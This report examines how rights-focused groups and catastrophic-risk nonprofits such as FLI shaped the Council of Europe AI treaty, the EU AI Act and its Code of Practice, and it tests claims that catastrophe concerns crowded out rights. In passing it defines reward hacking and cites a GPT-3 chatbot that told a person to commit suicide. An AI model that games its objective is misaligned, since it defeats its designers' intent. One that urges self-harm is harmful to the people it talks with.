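# Rights groups and catastrophic-risk nonprofits in the drafting of international AI rules

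## The two groups of organisations and the complaint

Since 2021 governments have negotiated several international texts on artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union passed the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. In July 2025 it followed with a Code of Practice for companies that build general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into their products. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, wrote a treaty. Governments also negotiated declarations at a series of summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and reached New Delhi in February 2026.

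Two groups of nonprofits with different aims sought a say in drafting international AI rules. Rights-focused organisations are digital-rights, human-rights, labour and AI-ethics groups that work mainly on discrimination, surveillance, privacy, workers' conditions and accountability. Catastrophic-risk nonprofits work mainly on very large-scale AI risks, such as loss of human control over AI systems or AI assistance with weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Many rights-focused organisations have complained that worries about catastrophe leave too little room for their own concerns, a complaint this report calls the crowding-out charge. They made it most publicly in an open letter before the Bletchley Park summit.

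In *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, Fenner analysed the policy and campaign documents that civil-society groups in Brussels produced on the AI Act. She found that long-standing digital-rights groups pressed for fundamental rights, while younger groups specialising in AI pressed for action on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something close to it. She attributes the difference to institutional, organisational and financial factors.

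### Rights-focused organisations

AlgorithmWatch investigates how automated systems affect people. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp list among its work a method for assessing a system's effect on fundamental rights, studies of election misinformation from chatbots in Germany and Switzerland, and reporting on data centres and on the workers who train AI. ARTICLE 19, named after the free-expression article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, campaigns on free expression. CDT Europe is the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), its staff criticised a draft of the Code and argued that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are clearly meant to cover risks to fundamental rights.

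Joint statements show most clearly what such groups ask of governments. In November 2021, 115 organisations called for an AI Act that put fundamental rights first. The Austrian group epicenter.works, which announced the statement in *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021), was one of ten drafters. The others included European Digital Rights (EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups), AlgorithmWatch, the European Disability Forum and Fair Trials, so the drafters extended well beyond technology specialists. When the EU institutions began negotiating the final text, 150 organisations repeated the call. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a signatory, explained in *150 human rights organisations call on EU institutions to protect people’s rights* that AI systems already monitor people in public spaces, interfere with the right to claim asylum and help decide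 who gets welfare, schooling or a job.

The ideas behind these demands come from human-rights law and the academic field of AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces that field to critical theory, the social study of science and technology, and applied ethics. AI ethics researchers tend to attribute a system's harms to the society and institutions that produced it. On this view, a hiring tool that rejects women reflects an existing inequality that a better algorithm alone will not remove. These researchers therefore propose largely institutional remedies: legal liability, public oversight, and a say for the people affected.

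### Catastrophic-risk nonprofits

The best known of these organisations in European policy is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which was founded in 2014 and began its EU work in 2021. In January 2022 its two Brussels staff, Brakel and Uuk, said in *AMA*, a public question-and-answer thread, that their priorities were to strengthen the AI Act and to win support for a treaty on autonomous weapons. FLI's *Cause areas* page carries a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it.

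The Future Society, a nonprofit with bases in the United States and Europe, turned to advanced AI in 2023. On its page *International AI governance*, it calls for shared prohibitions, or "red lines", and common systems for reporting and containing AI incidents. It also helps governments, mainly those of middle-sized powers, develop and adopt robust rules for powerful AI. Pour Demain, a think tank with staff in Brussels and Switzerland, advertised for an *AI Safety Policy Programme Lead* to run a team of four or five people, push for strong implementation of the Code and seek more research money for safe AI. That is a small operation, so "better funded" may fit some of these organisations much better than others. Its staff can still bring useful experience. Jimmy Farrell, who co-leads its EU work, previously worked on the AI Act in the secretariat of a European Parliament committee, according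 to his contributor page at Tech Policy Press.

Roytburg and Miller trace the research field of AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if machines became far more capable than people. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such worries into engineering questions. One is reward hacking, where a system satisfies the literal measure of success without doing what its designers wanted. Another is scalable oversight, or how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot fully check. Researchers in this tradition usually attribute failures to the objective the system pursues, and look for remedies in testing, technical controls and limits on development.

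### Where the line blurs

FLI supported rights demands early on. When asked whether they worked with people concerned about bias and fairness, Brakel and Uuk replied that FLI coordinated with other technology groups in Brussels and had backed an EDRi statement on the AI Act. This was apparently the statement that 115 organisations had launched two months earlier. FLI's *Frequently Asked Questions* now list addiction, psychological harm to children and job losses among the damage AI does today. The Future Society counts children's safety and rights among the risks it works on. On the rights side, Müller and Spielkamp write that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making them the sole focus.

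*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that catastrophic and lesser harms from AI are continuous, so it is a mistake to draw a line between them. On this view, reserving the word "safety" for future catastrophes would make safety work less effective and could let developers talk about safety while they resist regulation.

Studies of researchers give mixed evidence on how divided AI ethics and AI safety are. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. But when a language model scored each paper's engagement with the other field, 95.4 percent fell into the disengagement category. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. However, 51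 percent of the researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both fields and were classified as "mixed". Both studies describe academics, who may not behave as lobbyists do.

### Effective altruism and longtermism

Much of the quarrel concerns effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and calculation to find where a given amount of money or work does the most good. It grew up around global poverty and animal welfare as well as risks to humanity's survival. Longtermism is the view that effects on people who will live in the far future deserve great weight in decisions now, and in its strong form that they matter most. The argument relies on expected value. If extinction would prevent 100 billion future lives, an action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 100,000 lives on average, which is more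 than most present-day programmes can hope for. Critics object to the guessed probabilities and to the idea that such sums can outweigh somebody's rights.

People can fear an AI catastrophe without accepting longtermism, because one might happen in their own lifetimes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call it an oversimplification to assume that everyone in AI safety is a strong longtermist.

Critics nevertheless connect the catastrophic-risk nonprofits to effective altruism through money, ideas and people. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of a project by effective altruists, has funded FLI, according to the EA Forum's entry *Future of Life Institute*. Müller and Spielkamp name both organisations when they describe the movement's influence on AI policy. The journalist Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* that many officials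 in the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office have links to effective altruism. "Links" can mean anything from a past grant to firm belief, so the claim is weak evidence without names and details.

FLI denies any affiliation with effective altruism or longtermism, and says that its operating budget comes from an endowment created by a single unconditional donation in 2021. Its Brussels staff did hold their 2022 thread on the effective altruism movement's forum, where they advertised a job and mentioned a new grant programme on existential risk. The choice of forum shows that FLI expected to find interested applicants there, but does not show who sets its policy.

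### How outsiders take part, and how far each text binds

States negotiate a treaty, and only states can adopt it. A nonprofit may comment on drafts, lobby the delegations, and attend as an observer if the negotiating body admits it, but it has no vote. The treaty binds the states that ratify it. They must bring their own laws into line with it, and it affects companies through those laws.

The Commission proposes EU laws such as the AI Act. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then amend the text and settle their differences in closed talks known as trilogues. Outsiders answer consultations, brief legislators and circulate amendments. The resulting law binds companies and public bodies, with fines for breaches. EDRi complained in *Packed with loopholes* that no legal framework governs how the EU consults civil society, and that groups with a rights-based approach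 had little opportunity for input in the Council and the trilogues.

Summit declarations are looser. The host government circulates a draft, decides which outsiders to invite, and can also ask for a wider consultation. The Future Society ran an official consultation for the 2025 Paris summit, with 10,000 citizens and more than 200 experts. No court can enforce a declaration, so its effect depends on whether governments later back it with funding or legislation.

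The Code of Practice lies between binding law and a voluntary declaration. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) describes four working groups with expert chairs, in which nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and academia commented on successive drafts from September 2024. The Commission appointed the experts who wrote the drafts. Companies may decline to sign the Code, but the duties in the AI Act apply to them anyway, and following the Code is a convenient way to show compliance. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) therefore calls the process "co-regulatory". Although the Code is voluntary, its wording can affect what a company does more than the wording of a declaration signed by heads of government.

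### Three claims inside the complaint

The two sides describe the dispute differently. Müller and Spielkamp write that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" as long as longtermist frameworks dominate, because those frameworks are built to override concern for present harms. Brakel and Uuk said that work on near-term and future AI safety "can go hand in hand". Both statements are too general to check, but the crowding-out charge can be tested if it is split into separate claims about seats, framing and displacement. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

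**Seats.** The claim is that catastrophic-risk nonprofits obtained more or better formal places than rights-focused organisations, whether as chairs, drafting-group members, invited guests or workshop participants. Lists of names and affiliations can support it, especially if rights-focused groups applied in similar numbers and officials rejected them more often. Lists that show parity, or a majority of rights-focused groups, count against it. A raw count can mislead because some places carry far more influence than others. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, reported in *Coded for Privileged Access* that participants in Code meetings could neither unmute themselves nor submit comments, whereas a chair who writes the draft has much more influence. People are also hard to classify by affiliation, since a university professor may share the concerns of either group without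 belonging to any of its organisations.

Framing concerns which risks a text names, in what order, and which of them create duties, and the drafts provide evidence of it. Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors objected in Tech Policy Press when the Code's second category of risks changed from "additional" to "optional". A *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), published by the 5Rights Foundation, complained that the Code left out risks to fundamental rights while it included loss of control. Texts that put rights first and barely mention catastrophe would be evidence against a general skew toward catastrophic risk. The treaty may be one, since *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) criticises it for failing to address existential risk.

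A report can also cover a balanced range of risks but favour one kind of remedy. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, makes roughly this objection to the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment prepared for the Paris summit. The report covers bias, privacy, labour markets and the environment alongside loss of control, but in his view it focuses mainly on technical fixes.

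**Displacement** is the claim that one side gains at the other's expense. Roytburg and Miller call it the "distraction argument", which holds that a focus on unlikely but enormous risks draws money, talent and attention away from harms that marginalised people suffer now. Staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, made a related point in *EU AI Act*, their comments on the Code's first draft. They expected work on some risk categories to leave too few resources for risks with better evidence.

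A claim of displacement needs evidence that something in fixed supply, such as places in a room, a funder's budget or a legislator's hours, moved from one side to the other. If a rights provision disappears from the same draft that adds a catastrophic-risk provision, that suggests displacement, but somebody else may have wanted both changes. The claim is doubtful if both sides gain or lose together, or if catastrophic-risk nonprofits fought to keep the provision that disappeared.

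### The rival explanation: governments and companies

Governments and EU institutions, rather than either group of nonprofits, issue the invitations and adopt the texts, and companies have the strongest financial interest in the content. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes how the French president, Emmanuel Macron, openly sought exemptions for open-source developers such as the French company Mistral, while large technology firms lobbied for themselves. It also credits the European Parliament with bringing fundamental rights into the AI Act, against pressure from the Commission. On the Code, Nemitz and Oueslati accuse the Commission of giving privileged access to a few leading American companies.

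*Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts industry at roughly 20 percent of participants. It shows industry resisting obligations that civil-society organisations wanted to make stricter and more detailed. The European AI & Society Fund, a funder on the rights side, describes similar opposition in *Standing up for safeguards* (2026), a briefing for funders that attributes the attack on AI protections to the Commission's deregulation drive.

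If this explanation is right, officials should have shut both groups out at the same moments, and a demand from either should have succeeded mainly when a government or a large company could accept it. But the two explanations can overlap. Müller and Spielkamp argue that companies find distant risks convenient because those risks do not threaten current business models. If so, corporate power would itself advance the catastrophic-risk agenda, though FLI's call for a prohibition on superintelligence fits that theory poorly. Bertuzzi's claim about the AI Office also raises the possibility that officials already hold catastrophic-risk views. A government decision could then also be a victory for those ideas, and a list of participants would not distinguish the two explanations.

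## The Council of Europe AI treaty and the exclusion of civil society from its drafting group

In May 2024, after almost five years of preparation and negotiation at the Council of Europe in Strasbourg, governments adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, the first binding international treaty on AI. Rights-focused organisations attended the preparatory meetings as observers, but states excluded them from the group that then wrote the treaty.

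### The preparatory committee and the drafting group

In September 2019 the Council of Europe set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to advise on whether a legal instrument was feasible and what it should contain. The Council's factsheet *CAHAI Composition* (2022) counts 129 representatives. Most came from states and international bodies, 26 from internet companies, and 17 from human-rights, civil-society and academic organisations combined. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews with people who knew the negotiations, reports that only member states could take decisions. Observers could speak, submit written proposals and join the working groups. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* lists Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Human Rights Watch among the observers in 2020 and 2021, along with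 the International Chamber of Commerce and The Future Society.

Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, wrote of this stage in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) that civil society had taken part in every meeting for two years and made substantial progress. In December 2021 CAHAI recommended that the future instrument cover AI systems developed and used by public or private actors. This later became the most disputed point of the negotiations.

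The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in 2022 with a mandate to negotiate the treaty. Its 46 member states could vote, while eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part without a vote. The European Commission negotiated for the EU. Hoxtell counts 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry who could attend the plenary sessions. Each new participant needed the consent of all the member states.

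At its second plenary, in September 2022, the committee created a drafting group and limited it to potential parties to the treaty. This admitted the United States, which had no vote, and excluded every observer that was not a government. Six observers protested by letter before the next plenary, in January 2023: AlgorithmWatch, CAIDP, Fair Trials, the Greek digital-rights group Homo Digitalis, the Istanbul Bar Association, and the Conference of INGOs (CINGO), which represents international nonprofits at the Council of Europe. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), they asked to join the drafting group or at least to observe silently. Four member states supported closer observation.

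The chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, answered that openness did not oblige the committee to open every discussion to everybody, and that outsiders had already contributed much through CAHAI. He proposed a plenary before and after each drafting session. Observers could suggest wording beforehand, and within days of the session they would receive the new text with an explanation of the changes. The committee accepted this and kept the drafting group closed. At the same meeting it admitted four more observers, including the European consumer organisation BEUC, so governments were willing to hear more nonprofits in the plenary.

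The arrangement worked less well than Schneider had promised. Hoxtell reports that the drafting group's papers were confidential, which stopped observers from consulting their members, and that the timetable left little time for comment. Civil-society representatives often repeated their written comments aloud in the plenary to make sure delegates noticed them. De Capitani, in *The CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*, expected observers to have less than 24 hours to review the revised text at the final session in March 2024. De Capitani sits on CAIDP Europe's board of trustees and wrote as a critic, but Hoxtell's interviews support the general complaint.

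### Who proposed the closure

*Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, by the European civil liberties monitor Statewatch, attributes the exclusion to the United States. It relies on a report by the news outlet Euractiv that the United States asked for a closed group so that countries' positions would not become public. Euractiv's anonymous sources added that the Americans had pressed the Council of Europe's secretariat, which wanted them to sign the treaty. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* and De Capitani repeat the Euractiv report, so three of the accounts that name the United States depend on one article with anonymous sources. Hickok and her co-authors, whose own organisation was an observer, blame "non-Member States" without naming any.

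Euractiv also reported that the committee had never formally decided to close the group, and that the secretariat had recorded the American proposal in the minutes as a decision. The official report of the January meeting contradicts this. It describes the closure as a decision of the September plenary and does not mention the United States. The states with votes could have reversed the decision in January and declined to, so the dispute about September matters less than it seems.

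Government officials told Hoxtell that a group of states alone would work faster and talk more candidly, since information and positions had been leaking. Hoxtell holds more parties responsible than Statewatch does, and lists limits on non-state participation among the European Commission's compromises as well as the American ones. Most likely, the United States asked for the closure and European governments found it convenient enough to accept. Hickok and her co-authors point to the Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention of 2001 as the model for closed drafting, though the more recent revision of the Council's privacy convention included civil society.

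### The letters of 2023 and 2024

The excluded observers kept objecting. In January 2023 AlgorithmWatch announced a joint statement with six other groups in *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention*. On 4 July eleven organisations wrote to the committee's chair and secretariat, according to EDRi's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023). The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which represented CINGO in the talks, first published the letter. The signatories regretted their exclusion and asked for a broad definition of AI, with no blanket exemption for national security or defence. They also asked for compulsory public impact assessments, criteria for banning unacceptable systems, and independent oversight with effective redress. Most were rights groups, such as Access Now and Fair Trials, but Pour Demain also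 signed.

At a plenary in late January 2024, the talks deadlocked over an American-led effort to confine the treaty's obligations to public bodies. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that also covered private companies.

AlgorithmWatch and ECNL collected signatures for an open letter demanding that the treaty cover the public and private sectors equally and that negotiators reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), the version dated 5 March 2024, lists 92 organisations and 28 individuals. ECNL gives a total of 130 signatories and mentions two similar letters to the US government and the EU delegation. The signatories included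 many groups from outside digital rights, such as ARTICLE 19, Wikimedia Deutschland, the European Federation of Journalists, the European Youth Forum and EUROMIL, which brings together soldiers' associations and unions.

Pour Demain also signed this letter, but FLI and The Future Society did not. They may not have been asked, or may have had other reasons, so their absence is little evidence of their views. Pour Demain later joined rights groups in a letter about the EU's Code of Practice. Its two signatures are stronger evidence of its views, because both times it publicly asked for what the rights-focused organisations wanted.

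### What the treaty says about companies

The secretariat's first text, or "zero draft", applied only to AI systems that the public sector operated. Several governments asked for it to cover companies too, but the UK did not in its preliminary comments. American negotiators said from the start that they could accept binding rules only for public bodies and for companies working on their behalf. Hoxtell explains that Congress had not settled its approach to AI regulation, and that the Biden administration's executive powers reached mainly federal agencies.

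Negotiators then argued over whether the treaty should cover companies by default. The EU wanted an opt-out model, under which the treaty would apply to companies unless a state exempted them. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the UK, wanted an opt-in model, under which companies would be covered only if a state chose to include them. Hoxtell concludes that the American model won.

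Article 3 is a little more demanding than that label suggests. A state must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working for them. It must also address the risks that other private actors create, in a manner consistent with the treaty's purpose, and declare how it intends to do so. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the page for the treaty in a Dutch government database, reproduces three such declarations. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies in full, the EU will apply them through the AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures" instead. A state therefore cannot ignore its companies altogether, but it can choose a much lighter response than the treaty requires for its own agencies, so the letter's demand for equal coverage failed.

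Companies needed little effort to get this result. Meta, Microsoft, IBM and others took part as observers, but the states excluded them from the drafting group as well. Hoxtell found that they mostly held back because they realised early that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for them, and that their attendance fell after the first consolidated draft appeared in July 2023. AlgorithmWatch's *Battle in Strasbourg*, published that month, warned of companies' lobbying. People in Strasbourg might not have seen lobbying in Washington, so the companies' quiet conduct does not rule it out. Their case still shows that a group can get what it wants without a seat in the drafting group if the governments there already share its preferences.

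The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), whose members come from national parliaments, had to give an opinion before ministers adopted the text. It unanimously regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", called the difference "a significant loophole", and urged member states to apply the treaty fully to companies when they ratified. Its position was close to the open letter's first demand, but it had no power to change the negotiated text.

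### The national-security exemption

Article 3 also exempts activities that protect national security. Shortly before the final session, De Capitani wrote that the United States and its allies had pressed for this exemption and for leaving out companies. Hoxtell later gave a different account, in which American officials argued for including national security. They reasoned that governments that disregard human rights, such as China's, could then join the treaty only by accepting limits on their security services. According to Hoxtell, the EU had broadened the security exemption in its own AI Act at the insistence of its member states, and the Council of the EU then gave the Commission no mandate to include national security in the treaty.

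Some of Hoxtell's interviewees may have wanted to make their own side look good, but their account is probably the better one because it fits the timing of the AI Act negotiations and explains why the Commission could not change its position. If so, the rights-focused organisations had a powerful ally and a powerful opponent on each demand. The EU supported them on companies, and the United States blocked it. On national security, the United States supported them and the EU blocked it. Each could accept losing the provision it had wanted, and the signatories of the open letter had no way to penalise either for conceding.

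The observers won a qualification to the security exemption. The adopted article exempts security activities on the understanding that they comply with international law, including human-rights obligations. The Assembly had proposed stronger wording, under which a state could claim the exemption only for activities that did comply. The adopted wording gives critics weaker grounds than the Assembly's would have to argue that an unlawful surveillance programme loses its exemption.

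Observers made further gains on points that demanded less of governments. Hoxtell credits civil society with the requirement in Article 16 that states assess the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and with language on environmental assessments in the treaty's explanatory report. Officials confirmed that the groups' arguments had influenced the wording. De Capitani had complained that the December 2023 draft did not expressly include the right to privacy, and the adopted treaty lists respect for privacy among its principles. The call for firm prohibitions was less successful. The zero draft had an article on prohibited AI practices, but the final text leaves decisions on bans or moratoria to national authorities.

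### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 and had 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the EU. The treaty enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three by Council of Europe member states.

The EU is the only signatory to have ratified the treaty. It ratified on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In October 2026 the Dutch database still did not list it as in force. The treaty needs at least four more ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states.

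*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, summarises the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's explanation for the delay. Jimoh calls the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments gain some reputation by signing, but ratification usually requires a parliamentary vote or new domestic rules, and entry into force would bring a Conference of the Parties to examine how states carry out their promises. Signatories already have a duty under the general law of treaties not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

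Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. European governments accepted weaker coverage of companies largely to bring the United States in, but may have got only its signature. The treaty changes little for companies operating in the EU, because the EU's declaration relies on the AI Act, which already applies to them.

### Catastrophic-risk nonprofits in the negotiations

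Rights-focused organisations lost their seats to states. No account of the closure suggests that a catastrophic-risk nonprofit asked for it, and it also shut out Pour Demain. EDRi's report describes the organisations behind the July 2023 letter as participants in the committee, so Pour Demain apparently had the same plenary access as AlgorithmWatch and joined it in protesting the exclusion.

The Future Society's observer status in CAHAI is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the organisation turned to advanced AI only in 2023, after CAHAI had finished. It was also one of many observers, several of which were rights-focused organisations. FLI signed neither letter. Nobody outside government could join the drafting group, so rights groups and catastrophic-risk nonprofits did not compete for its seats. The case does not show which of them officials would have favoured if they had reserved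 a few places for nonprofits.

The treaty's framing favoured rights. CAHAI's terms had centred on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the principles that states adopted include dignity, non-discrimination, privacy and accountability. They also include reliability and safe innovation, but none is specifically about loss of control or mass-casualty weapons, which is why *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* objected to the treaty. The negotiations covered the dangers that concerned rights-focused organisations, but these organisations complained, with good reason, that governments had weakened the obligations attached to those dangers.

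There is also little evidence that concerns about catastrophic risk displaced those of rights groups. The rights groups' two central demands failed because the United States would not accept binding rules for companies and the EU would not accept them for national security. No provision on catastrophic risk took their place.

Rights groups and catastrophic-risk nonprofits might both have gained from stricter rules on early research and development. Civil-society organisations wanted clear obligations to begin at that stage, and some asked for compulsory human-rights assessments during design. Officials feared that detailed rules would stifle innovation and wanted to concentrate on how people use AI. The adopted treaty covers the whole life of a system but leaves states wide discretion over the early stages. Catastrophic-risk nonprofits had a different reason to want stricter rules there,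 since a sufficiently dangerous model could cause harm before its developer released it.

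## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, 2021 to 2023

During the Council of Europe talks, both groups of nonprofits pressed the EU for firm rules on the developers of AI models. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and legislators reached a political agreement in December 2023, after a dispute over general-purpose models nearly caused the whole law to fail.

### Why the Commission's proposal missed these models

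The Commission modeled its approach on EU product-safety law. It wanted to ban a few uses of AI, attach strict requirements to a list of "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and leave most others alone. A system's category depended on its "intended purpose", the use specified by its provider, the company that places it on the market. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, trace the difficulty of applying this scheme to the rise of models without an intended purpose.

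A firm that turned a language model into a tool for screening job applicants would have had to test and document that tool. The model's developer would usually have had no such duty, although it knew far more about how the model worked. Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* describes this as an effective exemption from several of the law's requirements. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, explained in NBC Washington's *Europe Should Make Its A.I. Regulations More Sweeping, Prominent Experts Urge* that many kinds of AI besides chatbots were not built for a particular purpose and would also have escaped these requirements.

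Software companies defended the exemption. BSA, their trade association, argued that including general-purpose AI would contradict the Act's main objective of regulating well-defined high-risk situations.

### What the Future of Life Institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its first paper on the Act, *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, in August 2021. According to *Literature note on Future of Life*, a reader's notes on the paper, it recommended accounting for the full and future risks of AI, strengthening fundamental rights, and boosting European innovation. One of FLI's examples was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that often linked Muslims to violence.

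In March 2022 Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), addressed a European Parliament hearing by video link. He asked legislators to apply Article 15 of the draft, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, to general-purpose systems (Jones, 2022, *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*). In its wider list of demands that month, *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), FLI called for a broader ban on manipulative AI, protection for whistleblowers, and an easier way to add new high-risk uses. It said it agreed with the consumer group BEUC on adding high-risk uses, and it cited AlgorithmWatch as an ally on transparency.

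The Future of Life Institute (FLI) proposed rules for general-purpose AI, written as draft legal articles, in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). Providers would have to comply with Article 15, meet the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible", assess foreseeable misuse and register their systems. An independent body would check their technical documentation and quality management before they could sell a system. FLI reasoned that a single flaw in a general-purpose system could spread to hundreds of products built on it. FLI did not mention extinction and cited as evidence anti-Muslim bias, leaked personal data, extremist content, and a chatbot built on GPT-3 that had told a person to commit suicide.

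FLI was more open about extinction elsewhere. In January 2022, Brakel and Uuk wrote on the effective altruism forum that their first European priority was the "(existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence". In *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, Jones (2022) wrote that the change could reduce current risks and also encourage a culture of safety as systems grew more powerful. Because FLI gave both reasons publicly, it is harder to conclude that it used discrimination as a more presentable argument for rules it wanted on other grounds. The two reasons are compatible, since a developer can test the same model for bias and for dangerous abilities.

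That newsletter was headlined "France backs major FLI position". France, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council, had proposed requiring builders of general-purpose AI to demonstrate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain a risk management system. This closely resembled Tegmark's request. Shortly before the proposal appeared, FLI had held a workshop for parliamentary assistants with Lilian Edwards, a law professor affiliated with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute on AI and society. Shrishak and Uuk (2022), in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof*, then made the case in the press. Shrishak worked for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group.

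The timing suggests FLI had some influence, but others were pushing in the same direction. Slovenia, which held the presidency before France, had already added an article on general-purpose systems, and several member states and parliamentary committees had suggested changes to it. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, had warned that an exemption would place the whole burden on the smaller firms using the models, and FLI cited this argument at length.

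By July 2023, ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to general-purpose models, and Parliament had adopted duties for "foundation models", the large models on which other firms build products. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, asked legislators to extend those duties to all general-purpose systems. They also wanted independent assessments, a new EU agency, and "know your customer" checks, under which a provider would find out how business customers used its model and could cut off their access if it found a risk. Catastrophic risks were now explicit, as Brakel and Uuk warned about systems that could create dangerous chemicals or help small groups develop biological and cyber weapons, as well as about discrimination and disinformation.

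### Politico's account of the Institute's influence

Politico wrote about FLI's Brussels office in late 2022. According to the summary by NEWS.am, an Armenian news site, Politico credited FLI with influencing some of the most controversial parts of the Act and reported that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it. Some people worried that FLI's concern with unlikely threats could distract from more pressing problems. Most agreed that its team of three had been effective. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German conservative legislator Axel Voss, called FLI's staff "rather pragmatic" and praised their legal and technical expertise, but thought they were sometimes too worried about the technology.

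Zenner was well placed to judge but not neutral, because Voss, the MEP he worked for, had put a version of FLI's definition of general-purpose AI into a draft opinion for Parliament's legal affairs committee. NEWS.am attributes the worry about distraction to unnamed people and does not identify any protection that suffered. FLI's own example of a safety failure was also from the recent past. Brakel told Politico that an algorithm trained to maximise engagement had contributed to the storming of the US Capitol.

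### What rights-focused organisations asked for

Rights groups directed most of their demands at the governments and companies that use AI on people. In a joint statement in November 2021, 115 groups called for outright bans on uses such as predictive policing and remote biometric identification in public, which includes live facial recognition. They also wanted anyone using a high-risk system to assess its effect on fundamental rights first.

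Such an assessment would require a police force or employer to work out in advance whom a system could harm, and to consult those people. Avaaz's *A Call for Strong Protections of Fundamental Rights*, a joint letter with a petition, illustrates the need with ProKid 12-SI, a Dutch police system that profiled children at risk of committing crimes. The system assigned the wrong risk level to a third of the children it evaluated, and the police wrongly registered more than 800 of them. Statewatch's *Civil society calls on legislators* reports that in September 2023 more than 60 organisations asked for these assessments for all high-risk systems. In Access Now's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, another large coalition objected to changes in Article 6 that would let developers avoid the law's basic requirements.

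These groups also wanted duties on general-purpose models, and they had asked for them jointly with FLI in October 2022. Eight rights-focused organisations, including EDRi, Access Now and Panoptykon, signed Open Future's *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022) alongside FLI and The Future Society. The signatories argued that the few well-resourced developers of these models should not pass responsibility to customers who could not see how a model worked. They cited extremist content, encouragement of self-harm, anti-Muslim bias and leaked personal data, but did not mention loss of control or weapons.

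FLI probably supplied much of the letter's text. The lists of harms and of products built on these models closely match FLI's paper of May 2022, down to the mention of "spambots", and the letter's definition of general-purpose AI comes from a paper by several FLI authors. But the signatories demanded more than FLI had. They wanted providers to meet all the high-risk requirements, without FLI's qualification "to the fullest extent possible". FLI may have contributed the expertise while the rights groups hardened the demand, or FLI's position may have changed.

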